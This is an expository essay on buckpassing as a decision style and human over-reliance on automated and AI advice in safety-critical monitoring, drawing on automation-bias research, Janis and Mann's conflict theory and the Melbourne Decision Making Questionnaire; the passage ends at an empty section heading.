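# Buckpassing and over-reliance on AI advice in safety-critical monitoring

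## Advice from machines and the work of monitoring

Buckpassing is the habit of leaving a decision to someone else to escape the stress or responsibility of making it. Psychologists count it as a decision style, which is a person's usual way of handling decisions, self-reported on a questionnaire. The questions are about leaving decisions to other people. Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025) give the example "I prefer that people who are better informed decide for me" in *Passing the Buck to AI*.

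Many jobs now come with a machine that recommends what to do, and people who habitually leave decisions to others may leave them to the machine as well. This hardly matters when someone is choosing a film. It matters more when the person is employed to catch the machine's errors, because a monitor who leaves the decision to the machine is no longer checking it.

### What a monitor watches

In a power plant control room, an automated system reads the instruments and displays warnings and recommended actions, which the operator can check against the gauges. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on experiments from the 1990s, the psychologist Linda Skitka gave participants a written scenario in which they were the operator. The computer and the gauges disagreed about whether a reactor was overheating. Shutting it down would cost the company money and leave some people without power. If the reactor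 was overheating, letting it run would pose no health risk in one version and release radioactivity into the surrounding community in another. Participants leaned towards shutting it down, much more strongly when radioactivity was at stake, and it made no overall difference whether the computer or the gauges had raised the alarm.

A radiologist reading mammograms sees the software's assessment beside each image and can check it against the image, earlier scans and the patient's record. Following a wrong "benign" can leave a cancer untreated, while overriding the software takes time and leaves the radiologist solely answerable for the result. On a ward, doctors can be penalised for overriding software even when they are right. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes NarxCare, an American system that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids.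 According to the paper, physicians who prescribe outside NarxCare's recommendations risk being flagged as "overprescribers", damaging their reputation and possibly losing their licence.

An integrated bridge system plots a ship's position and keeps it on the planned track. The officer of the watch can check the plot against the radar, the depth of the water, and visible lights and buoys. On June 10, 1995, the passenger ship Royal Majesty, bound from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. Her officers believed she was about 17 miles from there. Nobody was hurt, and damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board's 1997 *Safety Recommendation* to the Coast Guard lists the officers' over-reliance on the automated bridge first among the probable causes, followed by the cruise line's failure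 to ensure that they were adequately trained. The board's *Marine Accident Report* also covers the performance of the satellite positioning system and the standards for designing and testing integrated bridge systems.

Bridge software has since moved from plotting positions to classifying contacts. In *A Bridge Crew's AI Alert Must Become a Judgment Drill* (November 2026), Tsipursky describes a hypothetical junior officer whose AI watchkeeping tool has flagged a contact as routine when an independent observation suggests otherwise. The officer must choose between overriding the tool, which may wake the captain unnecessarily, and following it, which may lead to a collision.

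In all of these settings, following the machine causes little trouble on most days because the machine is usually right. Overriding it always has some drawback, such as lost minutes, an explanation to a superior, or occasionally a shutdown or a needless change of course. This difference gives everyone a reason to follow the machine, whatever their decision style, and any effect of buckpassing would be in addition to it.

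### Errors of acting and errors of missing

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output, or its silence, instead of checking the available evidence. It produces two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation. In an experiment by Mosier and colleagues (1992), described by Jovchevski and colleagues, pilots faced a simulated engine fire with an automated checklist that wrongly advised shutting down the healthy engine. Of these pilots, 75% shut it down, compared with 25% of those who used a traditional checklist. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not report it. For example, an aircraft on autopilot drifts from its planned altitude without triggering an alert, and the pilot doesn't notice that the altimeter reading doesn't match the flight plan.

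Skitka used a simplified flight simulator to measure how often people miss events that an automated aid fails to announce and how often they follow its wrong directives. Eighty undergraduates tracked a target with a joystick while monitoring gauges and a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses, and she told them that the aid could err but the gauges and map never did. The aid gave no message for six of the 100 events. Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for participants without it. For another six events, the aid issued a directive that the gauges or map contradicted, and participants followed an average of 3.92 of these directives. Only one person followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

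The aid still improved performance overall. Students who had it responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those without it. A monitor who relies on a good system will often do better than one who ignores it, so a tendency to defer is not a fault in itself, but it does harm in the few cases where the system fails.

Another result from this experiment comes close to buckpassing. Participants who agreed afterwards that the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both kinds, with correlations of .44 for omission and .66 for commission. The belief that the aid improved accuracy predicted errors almost as well, at .44 and .59. The analysis included only 39 people. They answered after the task, so they may have been describing what they had just done, whereas a decision style is supposed to exist beforehand.

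### Reliance, too much and too little

Reliance means following the machine's advice, and researchers learn most about it from cases where the advice differs from the person's own judgement. If a doctor and a program give the same diagnosis, their agreement doesn't show whether the doctor followed the program. Most researchers now therefore ask people to decide first, then show them the advice and let them change their minds. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this procedure in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed.

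They also distinguish reliance, which is behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude. One can change without the other. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists rated identical advice less favourably when it carried an AI label, but relied on it just as much.

Over-reliance is following the machine's advice when it is wrong, as when a radiologist correctly judges a scan clear but changes the verdict after the machine falsely flags it. Under-reliance is rejecting the advice when it is right, as when a doctor dismisses a correct warning that two drugs interact. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, treat both as forms of miscalibrated trust, meaning trust that doesn't match what the system can do. When the person and the machine disagree and one of them is right, there are four possible outcomes, depending on which one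 is right and whether the person follows the advice.

| Person's first judgement | Machine's advice | Final decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Justified override |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Helpful reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |

Some studies measure over-reliance more loosely than the table does. Ten of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed score it from the final decision alone, so a person who was wrong from the start and stayed wrong can count as having followed the machine. A comparison group working without AI guards against this. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) studied pilots choosing a diversion airport. The AI recommended Hanover, and the researchers had marked picking Hanover without considering the traffic there as the choice to avoid. One of eight pilots working without AI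 made that choice, compared with six, four and three out of eight in the groups given three different forms of AI support. With groups this small, only the gap between six and one is hard to attribute to chance.

Asking people to decide before and after advice also cannot detect omission errors in monitoring, because these errors happen when no advice arrives. A study using this method can therefore report low over-reliance without showing whether the same people would have noticed a failure that the machine did not signal. Skitka's design detects such errors by presenting the same events to all participants and giving only half of them an aid.

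### Weak and strong automation bias

Two pilots can make the same commission error for different reasons. One follows the checklist and shuts down the wrong engine without looking at the engine instruments. The other looks at them, sees that they contradict the checklist, and shuts down the engine anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues call the first case *weak* automation bias and the second *strong* automation bias. Either label applies only if the person could realistically have used the contrary evidence, so neither fits an operator whose workload left no time for checking.

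Their example of the weak form comes from Lyell and colleagues (2017), who had 120 final-year medical students prescribe drugs on a simulated electronic system. In the simpler scenarios, wrong advice from the system raised commission errors by 65.8% and omission errors by 33.3%, compared with prescribing without advice. The students made commission errors partly because they looked up less of the information that would have exposed the mistake.

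Evidence for the strong form comes from Rosbach and colleagues (2025), who asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the proportion of tumour cells in tissue, with and without AI assistance. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts replaced their own assessment with a contradictory one from the AI. Twenty-nine of those changes improved the estimate. The other 38, about 7% of all assisted estimates, overturned an assessment that had been correct.

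A sceptic can answer that an expert who is unsure of an estimate acts sensibly in taking the machine's, and that Rosbach and colleagues did not control for confidence. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that whether trust is well placed depends on how much the system deserves, not on how unsure its user feels. That is correct but incomplete, because the pathologists could not know beforehand which changes would turn out badly. Changing their estimates helped 29 times and hurt 38 times, which looks more like a modest misjudgement than giving up their own judgement.

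Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence, though from a laboratory game. Players judged from a partner's record whether the partner would cooperate, and then decided whether to cooperate themselves. Among those who thought it very likely that the partner would not, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% did when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged it. Advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect. In contrast, Skitka's participants showed no general preference for the computer in written scenarios set in an aircraft, a car and the nuclear plant, which gave the computer's reading beside the gauges and stated how reliable each was. She concluded that commission errors come mainly from not looking. It is still unclear how often working monitors look and then defer to the advice anyway.

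Buckpassing could involve escaping a decision either by never opening the evidence or by opening it and letting the machine decide. Experimenters need different measures to detect each. Time spent and screens opened will show a failure to check, while changed answers will show deference after checking.

### Two meanings of "vigilance"

In research on decision styles, "vigilance" means searching carefully and weighing options before deciding. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have long used the same word for staying alert for rare signals over a long watch. Calling the second meaning "sustained attention" is clearer and leaves "vigilance" for the decision style.

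Even the literature on automation bias shifts between vigilance as a decision style and vigilance as attention. Mosier and colleagues (1998) defined automation bias in terms of a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", which is close to the decision style. Skitka headed her simulator study with the question whether people are less vigilant in automated settings, and she counted missed gauge readings and map points, which have more to do with attention.

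A radiologist who scores high on vigilance will probably examine every region the software has marked carefully, but the questionnaire does not measure whether she will notice an unmarked tumour on the last image of a long afternoon. Mei and colleagues found that people with higher vigilance scores spent longer looking through an AI's explanations. A reader who took "vigilance" in its human-factors sense of sustained attention could mistake this for evidence that such people catch silent failures, and so assume a connection between decision style and monitoring that nobody has tested.

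### Two research traditions

The study of decision styles grew out of the psychology of stress. Irving Janis and Leon Mann held that serious choices are stressful, and their conflict theory describes five ways of coping with them. Mann and colleagues later built the Melbourne Decision Making Questionnaire (MDMQ), whose 22 items score vigilance, hypervigilance (hurried, anxious search), buckpassing and procrastination. As Mei and colleagues summarize the theory, everyone can use all of these patterns but relies on some more than others, and how much they rely on each can change with circumstances. A high buckpassing score therefore indicates a tendency that may appear in one setting but not another.

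Research on automation bias began in aviation, where Mosier, Skitka and their collaborators at NASA studied a new source of mistakes in aircraft that designers had automated to reduce mistakes. They looked for the causes of these mistakes in the aid's reliability, the display, the crew and the training. The two competing explanations since then have been that people use the machine to save mental effort and that they trust it more than it deserves. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, combined this research with work on complacency, which researchers had usually treated separately. Complacency here means that people who supervise automation are worse at detecting malfunctions. The field has since spread to medicine, law and public administration. Romeo and Conti's review of automation bias in work with AI covers 35 studies and 19,774 participants.

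The two traditions developed largely apart. Skitka cites Milgram on obedience and several papers on social loafing, the tendency to work less hard in a group, but nothing by Janis or Mann. She did look for individual differences in the preference for automated advice, but none held up across her scenarios. She thought this might be because the scenarios produced so little automation bias, and she recommended continuing the search. More than 25 years later, Mei and colleagues still described the influence of decision patterns on reliance on AI as a gap in the research.

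Research has only recently connected buckpassing with reliance on AI advice. The experiment in *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (2026) included a general questionnaire on decision-making style, separate from the MDMQ, with items about needing other people's help and putting decisions off. Mei and colleagues studied the connection directly by measuring the decision patterns of 810 people and having them sort food facts from myths, with ChatGPT's verdicts and explanations available on request. The participants did not have to monitor a system.

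## How conflict theory explains passing the buck

According to conflict theory, people habitually leave decisions to others because of stress. Janis and Mann (1977), in *Decision making*, argued that an important choice makes a person both want and not want to take a course of action, and that this conflict is unpleasant. The stress is greater the more goals the person expects to miss, the more important those goals are, and the more firmly the person is committed to their present course. Under very little stress, people hardly think about the choice, and under a great deal, they think badly about it or try to avoid it. They are most likely to think carefully under moderate stress.

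Janis and Mann built the theory on research into emergencies such as floods, tornadoes, air raids and severe illness. They extended it to any decision where the person is aware of at least one mildly worrying consequence, but warned that it might not apply to hypothetical choices in a laboratory, which seldom cause stress. The theory therefore covers an operator deciding whether to shut down a real reactor, but may not cover a volunteer reading about a reactor on paper, as in Skitka's scenarios.

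### Four questions

According to the theory, a person who meets a new threat or opportunity works through up to four questions:

1. Are there serious risks in carrying on as I am?
2. Are there serious risks in changing?
3. Is it realistic to hope for something better than the least bad option I can see?
4. Is there enough time to look for it?

A "no" ends the sequence and determines how the person copes, while a "yes" or "maybe" leads to the next question. The answers are the person's own beliefs, which may be wrong. Tait (1986) describes the five resulting coping patterns in *Strategic Organizational Decisions and Stress*, a thesis testing the theory on company executives.

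| Carrying on risky? | Changing risky? | Hope of something better? | Time to search? | Pattern | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | – | – | – | Unconflicted adherence | Carries on without considering alternatives |
| Yes | No | – | – | Unconflicted change | Takes a prominent alternative without weighing it |
| Yes | Yes | No | – | Defensive avoidance | Escapes the decision and avoids reminders of it |
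| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Hypervigilance | Skims the obvious options and seizes the first that promises relief |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Vigilance | Searches thoroughly and weighs consequences before choosing |

Two of these patterns involve advice. In unconflicted change, people adopt whatever is "most obvious or most strongly recommended" (Filipe, Alvarez and colleagues, 2020, *Validation and invariance across age and gender for the Melbourne Decision-Making Questionnaire*). When a control-room display flashes a single recommendation, the recommended action fits both descriptions.

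Vigilant people also take advice, as one step among several. Janis and Mann gave seven criteria for vigilance, each of which people can meet to a greater or lesser degree. A vigilant person considers a wide range of options, works out which goals are at stake, weighs the drawbacks and risks of each option, and looks for new information. They take expert judgement into account even when it goes against their first preference, re-examine all the options before choosing, and plan how to carry out the choice and what to do if it goes wrong. A vigilant monitor may therefore follow the machine's advice often, so following it is not in itself evidence of a poor decision.

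### An operator and a recommended shutdown

An operator might be running a generating unit at night when her monitoring system reports that a pump is failing and recommends a shutdown. Her present course would be to keep the unit running.

Suppose the operator thinks that a failing pump could wreck the unit and that a needless shutdown would cut off customers. She also thinks a closer look may reveal a better option, and she has half an hour to look. These are the conditions for vigilance. She compares the pump's temperature with its vibration, sends a technician to inspect it, and works out whether running at half load would give her more time. Then she accepts or rejects the recommendation.

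If she has ninety seconds instead of half an hour, and everything else is the same, she becomes hypervigilant. She flicks between screens, takes in little, and clicks "accept" because that will stop the alarm. If the first screen she opens happens to look normal, she may click "reject" just as hastily.

Suppose she has the half hour again but no hope of finding a better option. She has seen this alarm before, when the instruments also gave conflicting readings and nobody ever found out which was right. She expects that after half an hour of checking she will still have the same two bad options and be responsible for choosing one. This expectation leads to defensive avoidance. She might keep waiting for another reading. She might ask the supervisor to decide, or click "accept" and write in the log that the system recommended a shutdown. Or she might talk herself into the shutdown by deciding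 that restarts are quick and customers will barely notice.

Suppose instead that a standby unit is ready to take over, so a shutdown seems to have no downside. She responds with unconflicted change, clicking "accept" and going back to her other screens without checking whether the pump is really failing or whether the standby unit will start.

Finally, suppose she believes the pump's sensor is faulty and that carrying on is safe. She dismisses the recommendation and keeps the unit running without testing the sensor. This is unconflicted adherence, and if the pump is failing, it is also under-reliance on the machine.

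Unconflicted adherence also fits a failure that triggers no alarm. The officers of the Royal Majesty thought their ship was well clear of the shoal, so they saw no danger in carrying on. A person who doesn't know there is a decision to make can't pass it to anyone. Under the theory, buckpassing therefore has a clearer role in commission errors than in omission errors.

### Why loss of hope leads to buckpassing

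Defensive avoidance takes three forms. People procrastinate, pass the buck, or bolster an option by exaggerating its good consequences and playing down its bad ones. Each form lets them stop attending to whatever makes them anxious.

Circumstances limit which form of defensive avoidance a person can use. An alarm with a deadline makes it hard to procrastinate, and an operator alone at night may have no supervisor to ask. But a machine that recommends actions is always available. If the operator can treat its recommendation as someone else's decision, the "accept" button gives her a way to pass the buck that gauges alone would not.

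Janis and Mann attributed defensive avoidance to a loss of hope. When every option carries serious risks, searching is worthwhile only if it might turn up a better one. A person who has given up hope of finding one expects more searching to bring only reminders of what could go wrong, whereas avoiding the decision at least relieves the stress.

A lazy operator wants to save effort, so she should defer most when checking is tedious and little is at stake, and check more as the stakes rise. For an operator who has lost hope, raising the stakes on both sides makes the decision more painful, so she should defer more. She may put considerable effort into deferring, such as phoning round for someone to take over or writing a careful log entry. Making the check easier would help the lazy operator straight away, but it would help the operator who has lost hope only if she believed the result would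 settle the matter.

The evidence for the role of loss of hope comes largely from examples. Janis and Mann illustrated defensive avoidance with Admiral Kimmel's failure at Pearl Harbor and the Nixon administration's failure to heed warnings of an energy crisis. These are reconstructions after the event, and it is hard to tell whether the people involved had lost hope or had simply misjudged the danger.

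A Yale experiment on the nuclear arms race, *Coping with serious threat*, was designed to test the role of hope directly. In the first session, participants answered a survey about how threatening they found nuclear war and how involved they were in confronting the threat. In the second, they watched a film that made the danger feel real. Half then received a message meant to raise their hope of averting a nuclear war, and the rest received a control message. A final survey measured their support for various arms policies and their tendencies to avoid the threat and to act against it. The theory predicted that the group given the hopeful message would avoid the threat less and confront it more.

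The message failed to raise hope, so the two groups did not differ in the one way the test required. The experiment therefore neither supports the theory nor counts against it. It does show how hard it is to give people hope about a grave threat just by telling them there is some, which matters to anyone planning to reassure anxious operators.

*Coping with stressful decisions* offers indirect support. Participants described two stressful decisions they were facing, one romantic and one about school, and reported three weeks later how they had dealt with them. Their confidence in their ability to handle the decisions influenced how they coped. This confidence is close to hope but not the same, because the operator may trust her skill completely and still believe that the instruments can't tell her what she needs to know.

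Some evidence also suggests that people ease a hard choice by changing how they see the options, which resembles bolstering. *Regulating Emotions during Difficult Multiattribute Decision Making* reported that participants who shifted their view of the options more before choosing found the choice less difficult, with a correlation of −.34 among about 60 people. This supports the idea that people try to escape discomfort, but the participants still made the choice themselves, so it does not show that handing a decision over brings the same relief.

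### One click, two reasons

A logged "accept" doesn't show which pattern led to it. The operator may have clicked after a careful search, in a panic, to escape the decision, or because a shutdown seemed harmless. Buckpassing and unconflicted change are especially easy to confuse because in both cases she may have checked nothing. In buckpassing she sees serious risks either way and wants the decision to belong to someone else, whereas in unconflicted change she sees no risk in the recommended action and so has no reason to avoid the decision.

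Asking the operator whether she felt stressed may not distinguish defensive avoidance from unconflicted change. A careers handout from the University of Calgary associates defensive avoidance with low stress and anxiety, and it describes much the same indifference in unconflicted change. That makes sense if avoidance works, since someone who has just got rid of a painful decision may well feel calm. An experimenter would have to measure stress before the operator clicks, while she still thinks the decision is hers.

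Another approach would be to change the situation and watch what she does. Suppose the display shows a reminder that the last two shutdowns were false alarms and left a hospital on emergency power. If she had accepted the recommendation because she saw no risk, she now has a reason to look at the gauges. If she had accepted it to escape the decision, the reminder makes the decision more painful without giving her more hope of getting it right, so she may be even more eager to hand it over. Or suppose the system shows its readings but gives no recommendation. An operator who is avoiding the decision should start looking for a supervisor to ask, or put the decision off. An operator who simply takes the most strongly recommended course no longer has a recommendation to follow, and nothing in the theory suggests that she would look for a person to supply one.

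The remedies differ for the same reason. An operator in unconflicted change needs to see the risks of the recommended action, for instance how often the system has been wrong and what a needless shutdown costs. An operator who is buckpassing needs a reason to think that searching will help. She might get a test that can distinguish a failing pump from a faulty sensor, a middle option such as running at half load, or a colleague who will talk the problem through without taking it over. A warning about the machine's errors, the obvious remedy for over-reliance, could backfire if she has none of these.

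Designers of medical decision aids have already used the theory in this way. *Employing a mobile health decision aid to improve decision-making* describes a trial for patients with advanced prostate cancer and the partners or relatives who help them decide. The programme addresses risk, hope and time together. Patients get more time to clarify their options and preferences with a balance sheet, and they have structured discussions with their care providers. The paper describes the trial's design, so it shows how to turn the theory into practical support but not whether that support works.

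### How well the theory holds up

Janis and Mann acknowledged that none of the studies available to them was meant as a decisive test. In one of their experiments, with Chaplin in 1969, students had to choose between a nasty taste and a loud noise, and their heart rates were highest when they announced their choice. Janis and Mann took this as evidence that having to decide is stressful. Tait objected that the threat of the taste or the noise could explain the heart rates equally well. Buckpassing should relieve stress that comes from deciding, but if the stress comes from what may happen next, an operator who lets the machine decide still has a failing pump to worry about.

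By 1986 Tait knew of only one attempt to test the model itself. For a study published in 1982, Perry, Lindell and Green interviewed 230 people living at three distances from Mount St. Helens, during the state of emergency over its threatened eruption. They expected those living closest to see the most danger and to be the least likely to carry on as usual. But people at all three distances saw about the same danger, so the researchers could not make this comparison. They still claimed support for the model, because everyone seemed worried and was looking for information. Tait rightly rejected this claim, since a test needs people who differ in how much risk they see.

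Her own test used questionnaires from executives at 263 manufacturing companies that had opened or expanded plants in the previous five years or were planning to. If the theory is right, executives should search more carefully as stress rises from low to moderate, and less carefully when it becomes extreme. Of her four measures of careful search, only the number of alternatives considered showed a hint of this pattern, and it was not statistically significant. Two others rose with stress, and the fourth was unrelated to it. Decision quality did not follow the predicted pattern either.

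Choosing a factory site may never have been stressful enough to reach the part of the curve where search breaks down. In a 1980 review of the book, Aldag pointed out that nearly all of its solid evidence came from situations far more stressful than those managers usually face, such as major surgery or escaping a fire. This defends the theory but limits where it applies. It may describe an operator facing a real reactor alarm well but explain little about a radiologist reading the fiftieth routine mammogram of the day.

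Another objection is that the theory treats careful search as the ideal. Janis and Mann described vigilance as a less strict version of optimising, which means comparing all the alternatives to find the best. The economist Herbert Simon had argued decades earlier that people have too little time and mental capacity for this, and reasonably settle for the first option that is good enough. A monitor who took all seven steps for every alarm would have little time left to watch the plant. Experienced operators can also recognise a problem from earlier cases without comparing options, and hurried search does better than systematic search in some tasks.

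*Vigilance in the Decision-Making Process Regarding Termination of Pregnancy Following Prenatal Diagnosis* (Gendler, Birk and colleagues, 2022) shows where the ideal can mislead. The researchers questioned 240 expectant parents after scans had found a heart defect in the fetus, and scored them from 0 to 21 on how fully they followed the seven steps. The 69 who chose to end the pregnancy averaged 18.51. The 171 who chose to continue averaged 10.15, and 47 of them had decided on the day of the diagnosis. The researchers call these swift decisions "non-vigilant and ineffective". But the score measures how people decided, not whether they chose well. Parents who would never have ended a pregnancy had little reason to research the alternatives. Similarly, an operator whose standing orders require a shutdown whenever a certain alarm sounds may be right to shut down at once.

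The theory is also hard to reconcile with the idea of a fixed decision style, because its patterns are states that situations produce. The same operator passed through all five patterns as one belief at a time changed. Janis and Mann held that all of the patterns are available to everyone. Filipe and colleagues also conclude that people pick a pattern to suit the time, pressure and circumstances, but they surveyed each of their 523 participants only once, so they did not observe anyone switching.

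*A vignette study of option refusal and decision deferral* compared how personal traits and circumstances affected decisions in short written scenarios. Indecisive people were slightly more likely to put a decision off, but circumstances mattered more. Indecisiveness did not reliably affect whether people refused all the options. The paper also cites an experiment by Ferrari and Dovidio in which indecisive people put decisions off more than others only when the risk was high.

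That last result suggests how a style could fit into the theory. Janis and Mann held that personality and past experience affect how a person sees a decision. A habitual buckpasser may be someone who gives up hope of a good solution sooner than others. In the vignette study, less confident people were more likely to defer, which fits this idea. If it is correct, a habitual buckpasser will handle the alarm as her colleagues do when the standby unit is ready, and differently only when both running and shutting down look dangerous. An experiment that gives people easy decisions could therefore miss the difference.

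## Measuring decision styles with questionnaires

Researchers have to identify habitual buckpassers before they can test whether these people give up hope sooner than others or rely more on a machine. In work based on conflict theory, they usually do this with the MDMQ. The meaning of a high buckpassing score depends on the items used to measure it, which have changed since Leon Mann wrote the first set.

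### From 31 items to 22

Mann's first version was the Flinders Decision Making Questionnaire of 1982. Six of its 31 items covered vigilance, and five each covered hypervigilance, buckpassing, procrastination, rationalization and defensive avoidance in general. Rationalization here means bolstering. A sample item in UBC Sauder's online guide, *Flinders Decision Making Questionnaire*, describes wanting to hear only about the option one already prefers.

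Mann, Burnett, Radford and Ford published a revision in 1997. They used factor analysis, a method for finding groups of items that people tend to answer alike, to compare three ways of grouping the 31 items. The simplest put vigilance in one group and everything else in another. The next had separate groups for vigilance, hypervigilance and avoidance. The most detailed kept all six scales apart and fitted the answers best.

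They then improved the six-scale model by dropping items that had too little in common with the others. They also merged general defensive avoidance with buckpassing, because people who scored high on one usually scored high on the other, and moved one defensive-avoidance item to hypervigilance. The resulting MDMQ had 22 items and four scales, none of which measured rationalization.

Because of the merger, a buckpassing score measures more than a tendency to leave decisions to other people. Two of its six items, one about avoiding decisions and one about deciding only when necessary, don't mention anyone else, so people who leave decisions unmade can agree with both.

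The revision also left no scale for unconflicted change, in which an operator accepts a recommendation because it seems to carry no risk. According to Filipe and colleagues, Mann's group thought it advisable to assess unconflicted change through rationalization, and unconflicted adherence through buckpassing and procrastination. But the finished questionnaire has no rationalization items. Psychology Roots' *Melbourne Decision Making Questionnaire*, a web page for students, reproduces what appears to be the 1997 paper's conclusion, which names only vigilance, hypervigilance and defensive avoidance as validated patterns. Measuring unconflicted adherence through buckpassing would also fit poorly with the theory, which treats them as separate responses.

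UBC Sauder's *Flinders Adolescent Decision Making Questionnaire* lists a Complacency scale in the version for teenagers, and the scale's name suggests something closer to the unconflicted patterns. The adult MDMQ has no equivalent. An operator who happily accepts every recommendation could therefore score close to zero on buckpassing, and a study that found no link between buckpassing and reliance would not show whether unconflicted change affects reliance.

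### Scoring an operator

People mark each item "true" for 2 points, "sometimes true" for 1 or "not true" for 0. Vigilance and buckpassing have six items each, so their scores run from 0 to 12. Hypervigilance and procrastination have five each and run from 0 to 10. Two of the buckpassing items are "I prefer to leave decisions to others" and "I avoid making decisions". An imaginary control-room operator might answer the six like this:

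| Item number | Subject of the item | Her answer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Preferring to leave decisions to others | Sometimes true | 1 |
| 9 | Avoiding decisions | Not true | 0 |
| 11 | Disliking responsibility for decisions | True | 2 |
| 14 | Letting the other person decide when either could | Sometimes true | 1 |
| 17 | Deciding only when forced to | Not true | 0 |
| 19 | Preferring that better-informed people decide | True | 2 |
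| | | Total | 6 |

Whether 6 is a high score depends on the comparison group. The 523 Portuguese adults in the study by Filipe and colleagues averaged 3.78, with a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) of 3.09. *Decision-Making and the Alternative Five Factor Personality Model* (Urieta, Aluja and colleagues, 2021) reports an average of 5.05 and a standard deviation of 2.67 among 1,562 Spanish adults. The operator's score would be 0.7 standard deviations above the average in the Portuguese sample, but only 0.4 above it in the Spanish one.

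Most of her points come from items 11 and 19. Item 19 needs particular care in research on automation, because a system with hundreds of sensors may well look better informed than the person watching it. In the Portuguese sample, item 19 averaged 0.98 points, while none of the other five buckpassing items exceeded 0.67. It supplied about a quarter of the average buckpassing score but was the item most weakly related to what the six have in common. People may agree with it because they respect expertise, not because they want to escape a decision. If high scorers on buckpassing rely more on a machine, the researchers should check whether item 19 alone produces the result.

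People's answers to the six buckpassing items are reasonably consistent with one another. The usual measure of this is Cronbach's alpha, which is closer to 1 when answers are more consistent. Filipe and colleagues, who count anything above .70 as good, found .86 for buckpassing, and Urieta and colleagues found .79. Two recent studies found .82 with a Turkish version (*The relationships between social media use, time management, and decision-making styles*) and .72 in China (*Commonalities and differences in trait-like, risky, and utilitarian decision-making styles*).

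Even so, a single person's score is imprecise. The alphas and standard deviations from Portugal and Spain both imply a typical error of about 1.2 points, so the operator who scored 6 could easily have a true level of 5 or 7. Scores are precise enough to compare large groups, but not to determine which of two operators is more prone to buckpassing.

Translated versions don't always keep all four scales. *The commission of crime from the perspective of decision-making differences* used a 19-item Chinese revision with three scales, which kept buckpassing separate from vigilance and a single "hesitation" scale.

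### Who scores high

*Cross-Cultural Differences in Self-Reported Decision-Making Style and Confidence* (Mann et al., 1998) reports MDMQ scores for 2,051 university students in the United States, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, Hong Kong and Taiwan. Vigilance scores did not differ between the Western and East Asian groups. The East Asian students scored higher on the other three scales, averaging 5.36 on buckpassing compared with 4.33 for the Western students. This one-point gap is small next to a standard deviation of nearly three, so many Western students scored higher than the average East Asian student. It is also unclear whether the gap is related to stress, because a student in a group-oriented culture may leave a decision to others out of politeness.

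Younger adults report more buckpassing. In Portugal, people aged 18 to 25 averaged 5.01 and older people 3.13, but the two groups did not differ in vigilance. Part of the buckpassing gap may come from the questionnaire items, because Filipe and colleagues found that younger and older people with the same underlying tendency answered some of them differently. Three of these were buckpassing items, including the one about better-informed people.

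Urieta and colleagues divided their sample into five age groups and found that buckpassing was highest among people under 30, lower in middle age and higher again after 60. The Portuguese study could hardly have detected the rise after 60, since only 15 of its participants were 65 or over. Age accounted for only about 3% of the differences in buckpassing in Spain. Because both studies surveyed each participant only once, they cannot separate the effects of ageing from differences between generations.

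Personality is more closely related to buckpassing than age is. In the Spanish sample, buckpassing correlated at .38 with neuroticism, the tendency to be anxious, low in mood and unsure of oneself. Low self-esteem was among the best predictors, and together with low energy for work, dependence on others and a lack of social warmth, it accounted for 18% of the differences in buckpassing. This fits the idea that habitual buckpassers find decisions more threatening than other people do. But neuroticism correlated even more strongly with hypervigilance, at .57, so an anxious person may be as likely to rush a decision as to hand it over.

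People with less education and lower-status jobs also scored somewhat higher on buckpassing, with a correlation of .20. Urieta and colleagues connect low social position with stress. The scores may also reflect jobs in which superiors make most of the decisions.

The same problem would arise with many people who monitor machines for a living. A plant operator whose procedures require her to refer certain alarms to a supervisor can truthfully say that she leaves decisions to others. None of the samples described so far consists of people in such jobs. Filipe and colleagues mention a 2018 study of military aircrews but give no scores from it. *Validity and reliability testing of the Swedish version* (2014) covered 735 patients, healthcare workers, healthcare students and teachers.

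Average buckpassing scores for students and volunteers are a poor guide to what is normal in a cockpit or control room. Airlines and power companies may already turn away people who dislike responsibility, or such people may never apply. If nearly all the people who do this monitoring work score low, a study of them could find no link between buckpassing and reliance on AI advice simply because their scores barely differ.

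### Asking for help and putting things off

The other widely used questionnaire is the General Decision-Making Style scale, which Scott and Bruce published in 1995. It measures five styles: rational, intuitive, dependent, avoidant and spontaneous. People with a dependent style seek help and advice before they decide, and people with an avoidant style put decisions off. Buckpassing resembles both of these styles, because a buckpasser turns to other people and escapes the decision.

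Aluja, Balada and colleagues (2024), in *Psychometric Study of Two Decision-Making Measures*, compared the two questionnaires in what appears to be the same sample of 1,562 Spaniards. Buckpassing correlated at .52 with the avoidant style and at .32 with the dependent style, so as measured here it is more closely related to avoiding decisions than to seeking help. The 1997 merger may partly explain this, since it brought general avoidance into the buckpassing scale.

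The General Decision-Making Style scale has no separate score for buckpassing, such as ringing the supervisor and saying "you decide". This matters for research on advice because operators can have a dependent or avoidant style without passing the buck. An operator who always asks for a second opinion and then makes up her own mind has a dependent style, and she may be an excellent monitor. An operator who leaves an alarm flashing while he waits for it to clear has an avoidant style, but he has not relied on anyone's recommendation.

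Aluja and colleagues also extracted one general factor from each questionnaire and found that the two factors correlated at .96. The preprint of *Psychometric Study of Two Decision-Making Measures* concludes that researchers can use the questionnaires interchangeably. That may be true in studies of how much trouble people have with decisions overall, but it is wrong for buckpassing, because buckpassing scores share only about a quarter of their variation with avoidant scores and a tenth with dependent scores.

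### One style or general distress?

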